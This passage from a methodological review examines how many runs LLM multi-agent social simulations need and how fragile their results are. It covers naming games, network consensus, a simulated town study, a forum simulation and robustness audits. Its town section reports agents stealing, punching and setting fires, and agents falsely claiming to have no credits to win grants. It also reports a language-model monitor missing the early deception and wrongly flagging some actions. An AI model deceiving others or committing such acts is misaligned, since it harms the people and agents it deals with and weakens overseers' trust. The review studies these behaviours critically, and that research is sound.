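- With "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", small Llama groups agreed on a word, while large ones often failed to agree at all.

To explain these cases, Flint and colleagues wrote equations for an infinitely large population, in which chance plays no part, and examined what happens near full agreement on each word. For most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the strong word is stable, or agreement on each word is stable and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. The set of starting points that lead to a given end is its *basin of attraction*. Large populations that begin with empty memories start in the strong word's basin, which is why their runs all end alike. When both words are stable, a large population that begins deep in the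 other basin should stay there just as reliably. Small between-run variance therefore does not rule out path dependence, because the runs may all have started in the same basin.

In Llama populations, agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, so the group keeps moving away from it. This cannot happen in the Moran process, where agreement is permanent once reached.

The stored table leaves out unreadable replies, timing and everything else that varies when a live model answers. It also works only because the game is so small. With ten letters instead of two, the same memory could hold about ten billion histories, and if agents write free text, the possible histories can't be listed at all. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents briefly justify their choices. Bias again appeared and grew with group size, but the higher cost limited the range of sizes they could try, and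 they say that reversals still need to be tested in this version.

### How much is luck?

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) builds a model closer to how language-model agents communicate, and derives how luck should depend on other factors as well as population size. Each agent's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible labels. A speaker draws a label from its belief and says it, and a listener shifts its own belief a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that label.

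The luck arises because a speaker has to name one option, even if its belief is 50% M and 50% Q. If it names M, the listener takes this as evidence for M and becomes more likely to name M to somebody else. Tanaka calls the result *memetic drift*, by analogy with genetic drift. If agents could pass on their whole beliefs, a population that began evenly split would stay that way.

To add a bias, he multiplies a speaker's odds of naming the first label by $e^h$, where $h$ is small. If a speaker names $m$ labels per message instead of one, then from a level start, approximately,

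$$P(\text{first label wins}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{mNh}{\alpha}.$$

Bias starts to outweigh chance at a population of about $\alpha/(mh)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way listeners move towards what they hear, $m$ is the number of labels per message, and $h$ is the bias. This has the same form as the result for the Moran process, with $\alpha$ and $m$ added. With $h = 0.01$ and single-label messages, the threshold is 20 agents if listeners move a fifth of the way and 80 if they move four fifths. If each message carries four labels, the 80 falls to 20. Two societies of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how much their outcomes vary between runs if the agents in one write longer messages or respond more strongly to them.

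In the theory, the number of interactions needed to reach agreement without bias grows as $mN^2/\alpha^2$, so a population ten times as large needs a hundred times as many. If a study gives every population the same number of interactions per agent, more of the large populations may still be divided when the study ends.

Tanaka tested this with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, using made-up labels, no points, and populations of 2 to 32 agents. Early movement away from an even split shrank roughly as $1/N^2$, and time to agreement grew roughly as $N^2$, as predicted. Each combination of model and population size had five runs, which is enough to see a trend across nine population sizes but too few to estimate how often each label wins. The times include only runs that ended in agreement, which may make the larger populations look faster than they are.

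In a separate test with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winning label varied between runs with 8 agents, but populations of 800 consistently chose "Cat". This result supports the claim that a weak preference can decide the outcome in a large group even when it is hard to see in a small one.

In Flint and colleagues' simulations, the typical number of rounds to agreement rose with the logarithm of $N$ at intermediate population sizes, much more slowly than the proportional growth in Tanaka's law. Their agents earned points for matching and were drawn towards a strong word, which probably explains the difference. Tanaka's law describes populations that move by chance alone, so it is unsuitable for planning the length of runs in which agents gain from agreeing.

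When five agents unanimously recommend a policy, they may have combined what they know, or they may have repeated whatever the first speaker happened to say. A single run can't show whether chance played a part. If replicates given identical evidence reach unanimous but opposite recommendations, at least some of the agreement comes from chance.

### Societies that settle without agreeing

So far any agent could meet any other, but an agent in a company might exchange messages with only a few colleagues. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each had three neighbours. They used eight networks and let agents remember their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Each of the 24 combinations of network and memory length had 18 usable runs, 432 in total, and each run consisted of 1,600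 meetings between pairs of neighbours.

The agents again chose among ten letters, with no detectable preference on the first move. Within about 200 meetings, the median run was down to three letters or fewer, but only a minority of runs reached a single shared letter within 400. Some of the others needed more time, since even the fastest-settling group of well-mixed networks took 419 meetings on average to reach its final state. In the more clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be each other's neighbours, several letters were often still in use at the end.

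Most meetings between pairs can succeed despite such a split. Suppose the 16 agents form two halves, with eleven links inside each half and two links between them. If one half uses M and the other Q, 22 of the 24 links join agents who agree, so 92% of meetings succeed. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured success rates of 89% to 94% in the clustered networks at the end of the runs. A researcher who recorded only the success rate could easily conclude that the population had adopted a common convention.

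Extending memory from 2 to 10 meetings slowed settling in the well-mixed networks, from 419 meetings to 615, but sped it up in the clustered ones, from 926 to 190. The clustered networks settled faster because neighbourhoods locked in their own letters without the whole population agreeing. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network.

The researchers used the run as their unit of analysis, which is right for comparing these eight networks. Their conclusions about clustered and well-mixed networks in general are less secure because they rest on only four networks of each kind, and more runs on the same networks would not change that.

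### Reporting outcomes with more than one peak

For a society that can end in several distinct ways, the basic result is the share of runs that ended in each, with continued disagreement counted as one of the endings. A mean with an error bar cannot replace these shares. Suppose a study reports that agents broke a safety rule in 50% of cases, give or take a few points. Half the agents might have broken the rule in every run, or all of them might have broken it in half the runs and none in the rest. An operator could plan for a steady level of violations in the first situation, but in the second would face either no violations or a complete breakdown. More runs would narrow the error bar without showing which situation is true, but a list of the results by run would show it.

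Such a list describes only the population size tested. Testing a small group can exaggerate the variety of outcomes. For example, groups of ten GPT-4o agents chose "White" in 28% of runs, but a thousand agents would almost never choose it. A small test can also miss a preference that will dominate in a larger population. In the Moran process, a type with a 5% advantage wins 56% of runs with ten agents and 92% with 100. Forty runs have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so at ten agents they would probably not distinguish this advantage from an even contest. The Llama populations that changed their preferred word, or stopped agreeing at all, are even harder to anticipate, because trends measured at sizes below the change would not have predicted it. A claim about a deployment of 1,000 agents therefore needs some runs at or near that size, with the agents connected as they will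 be in use.

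## How many runs have published studies made, and what did they claim?

A researcher can run a two-letter naming game hundreds of times, but a simulated town with money, elections and two weeks of memories costs far more to run. A published study of such a town may report only one run per condition. Emergence World, which newspapers and science sites covered in 2026, is a useful case because its builders made broad claims, stated their caveats and published enough detail for readers to check some of the claims and caveats.

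### Five towns in fifteen days

Akkil and colleagues set up five copies of the same town with ten agents each. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and one with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five had the same roles, rules, starting resources and schedule of weather and news, and the simulation covered 15 days.

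An agent's energy drains constantly, and the agent dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on the grants. It can also steal credits, punch other agents and set fire to buildings. The prompt describes theft as illegal and violence as criminal, but it also lists punching as a way to restore "influence", one of four needs an agent must maintain. The designers created this conflict deliberately, so the crime count partly measures how each model handles mixed instructions.

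The towns ended very differently. The crime counts below come from the company's blog post, in which Akkil and colleagues first described the results:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Stability |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Shared hallucination |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 | Collapse |
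| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 | Dysfunction |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Complexity |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to the town's constitution. The Grok agents began punching each other within hours. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but neglected their own survival.

### What "several times" leaves open

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", that the numbers varied, and that each town's qualitative behaviour stayed the same. They present one "representative" run per town. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives the number of runs or explains how the researchers chose the representative ones.

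The number of runs matters. If "several" means three, and none of the three Claude towns had any crime, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a Claude town has crime would still reach 71%. With ten crime-free runs, it would reach 31%.

The logs do not fill this gap, because the release the paper describes covers only the representative runs. In mid-June 2026, Akkil and colleagues' GitHub page for the project still listed the record of the agents' tool calls as "coming soon", and the planned record covered only the five towns already shown. The researchers have already paid for the other runs, so listing the survivors and crimes in each would add very little expense.

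It is also unclear what "the same qualitative behaviour" means, because the labels in the table, which the researchers assigned by hand, do not follow the paper's definitions. By those definitions, a town has collapsed if fewer than half of its original agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. That describes the GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town as well as the Grok town. The GPT-5-mini town was labelled "dysfunction", which requires an intact population, but all ten of its agents died. If one run can fit two labels, a report that several runs received the same label is hard to interpret. The researchers say that a later revision will compare their labels with a language model's.

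The crime counts for the mixed town also differ, with 352 in the blog post and 237 in the paper. The vote counts for the Claude town match exactly, which suggests that at least that town's figures come from the same run in both. Different definitions of crime may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The GitHub page counts intimidation and the paper's definition covers only punches, thefts and arson, yet the paper's 237 includes at least one act of intimidation. The paper also gives two arson counts for an agent called Flora, 28 in a table and 56 in an appendix. These discrepancies do not change which towns were violent, but they make the exact numbers unreliable.

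### Attractors, early warnings and drift

Akkil and colleagues draw three larger conclusions from the five towns. The first is that the towns settled into a small number of distinct "attractors" instead of spreading along a continuum. An attractor is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points, but the researchers started every town in the same state. They also gave each town a different label, so their results don't show towns clustering around a few states.

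The second conclusion is that early signs could predict how a town would end up, and the researchers argue that outcomes were essentially fixed within the first week. For two towns this is true almost by definition, since the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents were all dead by the end of that week. Also, if every run of a given town ends the same way, as the researchers report, then knowing the model is enough to predict the outcome, and an operator gains nothing from watching the first week. Early signs are useful only where runs of the same condition end differently, and the paper presents no such runs.

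The Claude town is a counterexample, because it had no crimes but the most confirmed deception of any town. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, although the town's ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The researchers used a language model to search the logs for rule-breaking, and it flagged nothing in the Claude town during the first nine days. All 29 flags came later, so an operator who had judged the town by its first week would have missed its main problem.

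The third conclusion, *normative drift*, is the most important for safety. Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it, so a model that is safe among copies of itself may not be safe in mixed company. They compared each model's violations, as a share of its actions, in the two settings:

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
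| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The drop for Grok is large and has a plausible mechanism. Punches and thefts in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation, which need two willing sides. But the comparison is between one town and one other town, and the agents' roles differ as well as their neighbours. The Grok town's rate averages over ten roles, while Grok agents held only three of those roles in the mixed town.

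For Claude, the whole change comes from three acts by one agent, Kade. After Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town, where it broke no rules. The three acts were part of one quarrel, so they are better counted as one event. If such quarrels arose at a rate of one per 4,122 actions in both towns, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in 1,826 actions. So the counts alone are not evidence that the mixed town changed Kade's behaviour.

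The log is better evidence than the counts. Kade listed the fires in a threat, and the Claude town had no arsonist to retaliate against. This supports the claim that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can respond to repeated attacks with theft. The blog post also suggests that safe agents can "learn" unsafe norms from their peers. Kade's quarrel with one attacker is weak support for that broader claim, especially since Lovely, the other Claude agent in the same town, committed no violations in about 4,000 actions.

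Akkil and colleagues also argue that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. Their evidence is that Kade broke rules in 3.6% of actions when Grok played the role in the Grok town, but in only 0.07% when Claude played it in the mixed town. However, rates also varied 13-fold among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town. Flora broke rules in 7.8% of her actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. Role, circumstances and luck could each have contributed to this variation, and one run is not enough to separate their effects.

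A similar problem affects the violation curve of the mixed town, which rose quickly and then flattened. In the paper, the researchers suggest that either the behaviour had run its course or the population had developed some restraint. They mention in the blog post that the curve flattened when seven of the ten agents died. The deaths are enough to explain the flattening, because fewer agents were left to commit crimes.

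### From the paper to the headlines

Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank and offer their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. They also note that they chose cheaper models to save money, so a company's best model might behave differently.

The press reported little of this. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, a story for Fortune, Angelo (2026) wrote in the headline that "Claude was the safest" and that Grok's town had died out within four days. The story describes five simulations and compares the models on crime and voting, but it does not mention that there were other runs or that the researchers had declined to rank the models. In November, Yetman (2026) still presented the result as a contrast between models that built stable homes and models that burned everything down, in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A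 Simulation Without Supervision*.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) attributes to the researchers the claim that the models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The logs from the Grok town, which had the most violent start, are evidence against this, since five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The headline raises the question of whether agents would do the same in the real world. It would be easier to test a separate question, whether the same town would do it again in another run.

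Like the journalists, Akkil and colleagues overstated the results. They write in their blog post that agent societies hit "tipping points" instead of decaying gradually, and that they found a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability. They infer the trade-off from the Gemini town, which had both the richest conversation and the most violence. A disclaimer about causal claims follows a few lines later, but readers will probably remember the trade-off better.

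### What a single run is good for

Akkil and colleagues defend their design as a demonstration of what the platform can reveal, and one run can be enough to show that something can happen. The Claude town, for example, had no recorded crimes but still contained fraud, which the researchers confirmed against the ledger of credit transfers instead of relying on a language model's judgement. A safety test that counts only crimes can therefore miss something serious.

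In the mixed town, the language model flagged 28 actions as deceptive. The researchers compared these with the town's records and found that 12 flags were correct, 7 were wrong and 9 could not be checked. Some of the wrongly flagged actions were accurate complaints about thefts and fires. This check was more useful than a few extra runs would have been, because the same classifier, left unchecked, would have inflated the counts in those runs too.

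One long run can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. On day 12 in the mixed town, an agent named Lovely published a statistical analysis of the other agents' aggression, with four predictions to score later. A researcher who spent the whole budget repeating a short test with a fixed list of outcomes would not have seen this.

The defence does not cover comparisons. For example, the claim that the Claude town had "the most" deception depends on how the researchers count. An agent that sends the same false plea to five others counts five times, and the researchers estimate that the 29 flagged actions in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Counting these repeated actions separately is pseudoreplication within a single run. The other towns had between 0 and 12 confirmed cases, so counting episodes instead could change the ranking.

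The gap between the towns, zero crimes against 683, is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it if the unpublished runs were as consistent as the researchers report. Readers cannot check that consistency, though, and without it the study is a demonstration rather than a comparison.

### Thirty months on a simulated forum

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a simpler society and ran it many more times. The society was a technology forum on Voat, a defunct website that resembled Reddit. Each run began with 50 agents and lasted 30 simulated days, with new agents joining and inactive ones leaving every day. The agents had no memory of their own. At each turn, the program showed an agent the recent posts and a short menu of actions, such as commenting or sharing a link, and the model chose one and wrote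 the text.

The researchers ran this 30 times with the same settings and with seeds 42 to 71. Publishing an unbroken block of seeds is a small but useful habit, because a missing run would leave a visible hole. They then took 30 separate 30-day windows from the real forum's history and calculated the same measures for each. The unit of analysis on both sides was a whole month of a whole forum. For each measure they computed a 99% confidence interval for the mean,

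$$\bar{x} \pm 2.756\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{30}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the 30 values and $s$ is their standard deviation. These were the results:

| Measure | Simulated months: mean (standard deviation) | Real months: mean (standard deviation) | Do the intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads started | 593 (32) | 569 (146) | Yes |
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) | No |
| Different users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) | Yes |
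| Daily active users | 37.3 (1.4) | 32.7 (9.8) | Yes |
| Average thread size | 2.53 (0.08) | 2.25 (0.22) | No |
| Average toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.020) | No |

A single run would have given nearly the same results for the activity measures. The number of comments varied by only about 5% between runs, so almost any run would have been well above the real average. The researchers could know this only because they had made the other 29 runs.

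Other results depended more on the run. If toxicity across runs roughly follows a bell curve, about one run in 15 would fall below the real forum's average, and a team with only that run would have reported that its agents were too polite. Tomašević and colleagues also tested whether the number of people each user interacted with followed a power law, a pattern in which a few users have a very large share of the connections. The pattern fitted 28 of the 30 real months but only 5 of the 30 runs, and any of those five runs, published alone, would have seemed to reproduce it successfully.

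The standard deviations of threads, comments and users were between 4.6 and 6.9 times as large across real months as across simulated ones. This is surely partly because the real months come from different periods in the forum's life, while every run restarted from the same settings. The agents' lack of memory may also have kept the runs alike, since it gives early events fewer ways to influence later ones. The simulation reproduced a typical month much better than the range of months. That would be a serious flaw in a tool meant to show how badly a forum can go wrong, and it can only be detected by running the simulation more than once.

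The wide spread of the real data also makes overlap more likely. The simulation had 14% more daily active users than the real forum, and the intervals overlap only because the real one is wide, running from 27.7 to 37.6. Tomašević and colleagues therefore describe the overlaps as rough agreement in scale, not close equivalence.

Across the thirty runs, average toxicity was a fifth too high. When the researchers separated opening posts from comments, they found that the simulated posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic than real ones. These two errors partly cancelled out in the average, and would have done so however many runs the researchers made.

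The narrow intervals apply only to this setup. When the researchers replaced the agents' personas with neutral ones in a separate ten-day version, average toxicity fell by 47%. The standard deviation between runs of the main setup was only 11% of the mean.

### Run counts across the literature

Studies differ widely in how often they run each condition. The table compares Emergence World and the forum with some of the studies from earlier sections:

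| Study | Society | Agents | Length of a run | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Town | 10 | 15 days | "Several"; number not stated |
| Kong and colleagues | Open conversation | 3 | 1,000 rounds | 3 |
| Curvo and colleagues | Shared lake | 5 | Up to 12 months | 3 |
| Piatti and colleagues | Shared lake | 5 | Up to 12 months | 5 |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Naming game on a network | 16 | 1,600 meetings | 18 |
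| Shimao and colleagues, hosted models | Policy committee | 5 | 20 rounds | About 20 |
| Tomašević and colleagues | Forum | 50 at the start | 30 days | 30 |

These studies are probably better than average. According to Tomašević and colleagues, a critical review by Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers report a single run for nearly all simulations of this kind, and judge most of them by whether the behaviour seems believable instead of comparing it with data. These habits reinforce each other, because a believable story is easy to find in one log, and a researcher who checks only for believability has little reason to run the program again.

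Researchers also tend to compare platforms by qualities other than the number of runs. Akkil and colleagues compared Emergence World with two predecessors, Smallville and Project Sid. Smallville, a simulated town that Stanford researchers built in 2023, ran for one to seven simulated days. Project Sid, in which the company Altera placed large populations of agents in the video game Minecraft, ran for four hours. The comparison covers length, models, environment, available actions, government and the mix of agents, but not the number of runs.

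Cost explains some of the differences in the table, but so do researchers' choices about how to use their budgets. The five published Emergence runs contain 70,489 actions in total. The 30 forum runs contain about 45,000 posts and comments, plus the agents' reading and searching. Each action in the town is more expensive because the prompt includes the agent's memories, relationships and plans, whereas a forum agent sees only a few recent posts. Akkil and colleagues spent their budget on long, detailed histories. Tomašević and colleagues gave up memory, and with it most behaviour that develops slowly, so that they could measure how much their results vary between runs.

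## Do published results survive re-running and small changes to the setup?

A confidence interval computed from 30 runs with different seeds covers only the variation between those runs, which all use the same model, prompt and method of recording the agents' memories. If another team describes the same agents in a bullet list instead of a paragraph, the mean of its 30 runs may fall far outside the original interval.

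Suppose replicates of one condition differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and the averages of equally reasonable versions of the setup differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{setup}}$. A team runs one version $n$ times and uses the mean as an estimate for such setups in general. The variance of that estimate is

$$\sigma_{\text{setup}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}.$$

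If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 20 percentage points and $\sigma_{\text{setup}}$ is 30, thirty runs of one setup give a standard error of 3.7 points, but the estimate's actual uncertainty is about 30 points. Increasing to 1,000 runs reduces the standard error to 0.6 points but leaves the actual uncertainty at about 30. Estimating $\sigma_{\text{setup}}$ requires changing the setup.

### One persona in three layouts

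In 2024, Salinas and Morstatter reported that adding a space at the end of a prompt could change a single model's answer. In a simulated society, such changes might cancel out over many interactions. Jinyi Ye and three colleagues tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026).

Ye and colleagues had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, written as a plain paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The researchers ran each version 30 times and used the run as the unit of analysis.

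Pairs with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs with the paragraph. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the same team's October 2026 follow-up, reports cooperation rates of 98.2% for the paragraph and 23.0% for the list, a difference of 75.2 points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). A team that had tried only the paragraph could have reported, based on 30 runs, that GPT-5.2 agents almost always cooperate.

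The program records "defect" if it cannot read a reply after one retry, so a layout that caused more unreadable replies would look less cooperative. This could inflate the gap, but unreadable replies would have to occur in most rounds to explain 75 points, which is unlikely when the model only has to return a move and a short reason.

The researchers also had single agents play against simple programs, one of which always cooperates. Against that program, an agent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so we can work out how often it defected from its average payoff. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points per round more than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so agents with the table must have defected in practically every round and agents with the paragraph in practically none. Agents with the table also earned 1.46 points per round more than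 agents with the bullet list, which means that agents with the list defected in about 27% of rounds. But when two agents with the list played each other, they defected in 77% of their moves. Retaliation is a likely reason, since an occasional defection by one agent gives the other a motive to defect too.

The follow-up measured how much of the sensitivity comes from agents meeting each other. It compared the average effect of the layout against four fixed programs with its effect between two agents:

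| Model | Gap in cooperation between two agents (May) | Change in the gap when agents face each other instead of fixed programs (October) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points | +48 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 points | +46 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 points | +29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 1 point | −9 points |

Interaction enlarged the effect of a small change for three models and reduced it for the fourth. A team that had checked its result only on DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout hardly matters. (The follow-up gives 7.7 points as that model's largest gap between any two of the three layouts, which is compatible with a gap of 1 between two of them.)

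Other edits had much smaller effects. Ye and colleagues showed agents the history of the game as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and most of the resulting shifts in cooperation were below 10 points. In the follow-up, the largest effect of memory format for GPT-5.2 was 6.2 points, about a twelfth of the effect of persona layout. A researcher could not have predicted from the two edits themselves which would matter more.

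### A network of a hundred agents

The same team also simulated a social network in which 100 agents hold fixed views on whether governments should regulate AI. Over 15 rounds, active agents post, repost or reply to what their neighbours have written, or do nothing. The team examined whether an echo chamber forms, meaning that agents mostly repost and reply to those who share their view.

In May, Ye and colleagues compared three networks that gave agents the same numbers of connections but differed in how often like-minded agents were neighbours. Same-side interactions made up 46% of the total in the network with the fewest like-minded neighbours and 54% in the other two. The researchers treat a share below 50% as mostly mixed contact and a share above it as an echo chamber. However, their second measure compares the mixing with what chance would produce, and by that measure agents in all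 three networks showed a preference for like-minded partners. Whether the 46% network contains an echo chamber therefore depends on the measure, and more runs would not change that.

They then varied which agents held the best-connected positions. The share of same-side interactions ranged from 69% to 76% across four such networks, so on this measure an echo chamber appeared in every one. But all four were in the same band of initial like-mindedness as the middle network in the first comparison, where the share was 54%. So networks in the same band can differ by at least 15 points, and 30 runs on one fixed network cannot show how much results would vary across other networks.

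The October follow-up repeated several of these tests with GPT-5.2 and did not always get the same answer, so robustness tests need replication too. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the chance-corrected measure by 0.030, but in the follow-up the rise was only 0.001. The May paper also found no significant effect of how often agents were active, while the follow-up found a clear one of 0.068. The two papers use different statistical tests, but the choice of test does not change the size of an average difference, so something in the simulation, the measure or the runs must have changed.

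The follow-up also tested the persona edit in the network by writing the agents' descriptions as either paragraphs or bullet lists. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched cases but directed it at the same target in only 55%. Contact across sides was about 5 percentage points higher with paragraphs than with bullet lists, and the chance-corrected measure ended 0.194 lower, a larger difference than the 0.145 between the least and most like-minded networks in May. Counting only posts, reposts and replies would not have revealed this change. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the final difference on the chance-corrected measure was not statistically significant.

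### Five experiments under new rules

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, made larger changes to other researchers' studies. They propose six requirements for simulations of human groups. Agents should have individual profiles, interact with each other, and keep memories. The prompt should not determine the result, the purpose of the experiment should not be evident to the model, and researchers should compare the outcome with real data. Only three of the 34 published studies they could assess met all six requirements. GovSim, the shared-lake simulation, did not meet the requirements for individual profiles and for hiding its purpose.

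They then re-ran five experiments after removing what they saw as the flaws. These are the results in the January 2026 version of their paper:

| Experiment | Original setup | What changed in the re-run | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | The prompt told agents to show confirmation bias | Removed that instruction | Share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
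| Friends and enemies | Agents could see who was whose friend or enemy | Agents had to infer this from a discussion | Share of "balanced" relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Agents passed on a message "as accurately as possible" | Removed the call for accuracy | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the herd | One agent read a count of other agents' answers | Agents discussed the question around a table | Agents followed the majority less, and in some versions not at all |
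| Growth of a friendship network | New agents chose friends from a list that showed each agent's number of friends | Hid the numbers and let agents talk in pairs first | The network came closer to data from Twitter |

The fake-news and telephone re-runs are the easiest to interpret because each removed an instruction and kept the task. Agents told to show confirmation bias did so, but without that instruction they often asked for independent verification. Zhou and colleagues also changed five other words in each version of the fake-news prompt, and the gap between versions remained, so editing the prompt did not by itself cause it. The crime counts in Emergence World have the same problem of prompted behavior, since the prompt listed punching as a way to restore influence.

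In the other three re-runs, the agents had a different task. The original herd experiment tested whether a model follows a majority stated in the text, while the new version tested whether it follows one it has to detect in conversation. Both results could be correct, because a model could do the first and not the second, perhaps because it misjudged what the others thought. These re-runs show how far a finding extends and are not failed replications.

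The balance figures are also hard to interpret without a chance level. Three agents are in balance if all are friends, if all are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. If a coin toss decided whether each pair were friends or enemies, five of the eight possible patterns would be balanced, or 62.5%, which is slightly more than in the original setup. If feelings could be one-sided and only mutual ones counted, the chance level would be about 8%. So the fall to 34.4% could mean that agents had stopped seeking balance, or that they still sought it, but less.

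The results of Zhou and colleagues support the conclusion that the wording or the task had a large influence in all five cases. They also make a stronger claim, that the published phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under their rules, but a third of the agents still believed the fake news, and the friendship network became more realistic.

### Rebuilding the naming game

When researchers rebuild a study from its description, each guess that fills a gap is an unplanned perturbation. Downes and colleagues examined this in their rebuilt naming game. They listed six choices that someone following the original convention study would have to make, such as how to lay out an agent's memory and what to do with an unreadable reply. They built a baseline and seven variants that each changed one choice, and ran every version with 20 seeds, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the agents:

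| Version | Runs that settled on M, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: memory as a table, newest meeting first, agent described from outside | 7 |
| Memory as a narrative | 9 |
| Memory as structured data (JSON) | 6 |
| Oldest meeting first | 9 |
| Running total of all points | 7 |
| Every agent meets exactly one partner per round | 11 |
| Random choice after an unreadable reply, without a retry | 7 |
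| Agent addressed as the player | 20 |

Only the last version clearly differs from the baseline. The original prompt asks the model, as an outside observer, what Player 1 should choose. Downes and colleagues instead told the model that it was the player, an easy mistake because most people would write the prompt that way. All 20 populations then settled on M, compared with 7 of 20 in the baseline, and they took about 5 rounds instead of 16. If the wording had no effect on which option populations settled on, a difference in counts this large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

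With only 20 runs, the results for the other six variants do not establish that memory format or pairing is unimportant. The baseline's 7 out of 20 has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%. A change that moved M's true share by 15 or 20 points would probably have gone undetected.

Before running the populations, the researchers tested the model alone, sampling 300 answers for each of seven artificial memories in every version. In the baseline, the model chose M 68% of the time with an empty memory. It also favoured M when they compared mirror-image histories, the test that had explained the winning letter in the original study. But the populations then chose Q about two times in three.

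Downes and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance, since 7 wins out of 20 is compatible with an even contest. A fair coin would give seven or fewer wins 13% of the time. But the single-agent test favored M, and if M won as often as agents choose it first, seven or fewer wins would occur only about once in 400 attempts. Among the remaining versions, seven describe the agent from outside, and M won 56 of their 140 runs. The 95% interval, roughly 32% to 49%, excludes an even split. This result is only suggestive, because the calculation treats the seven versions as equivalent and their runs as independent.

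The result is harder to attribute to chance in the version that addresses the agent as the player, where the mirror-image test favoured Q but M won every run. The single-agent test probably failed because seven memories are a tiny sample of the histories that agents meet in a game, and because the outcome in a population that agrees within five rounds depends heavily on first choices, 59% of which were M in this version. A safety evaluation that tests only one agent may therefore get even the direction of the group's behaviour wrong.

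All these results come from a rebuilt game with a different model and temperature, so they do not show that the original populations would have behaved differently if the agent had been addressed as the player.

### Does the model already know the game?

A result can survive every rewording and still be misinterpreted. Soon after the convention study appeared, Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that its agents might simply be repeating material about such games from their models' training data. Such overlap between a test and a model's training data is called data leakage.

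Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would end up with a single convention, although the question already assumed some kind of convergence. They doubt that replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols would help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. A completely new game would avoid the problem but would have no human results to compare with.

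They also object that the program itself narrows an agent's options. After a match, it removes the agent's other words, so it is not surprising that the agent repeats the successful one.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that removing words treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why some win more often. Their main answer to the leakage argument is that the models misidentify the game. They asked each model five times whether it faced one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. The strategy in the models' answers is the textbook one for two players, which is to stick with the first successful word. If agents followed it, different pairs would keep different words and the population would stay divided, but the simulated populations reached agreement.

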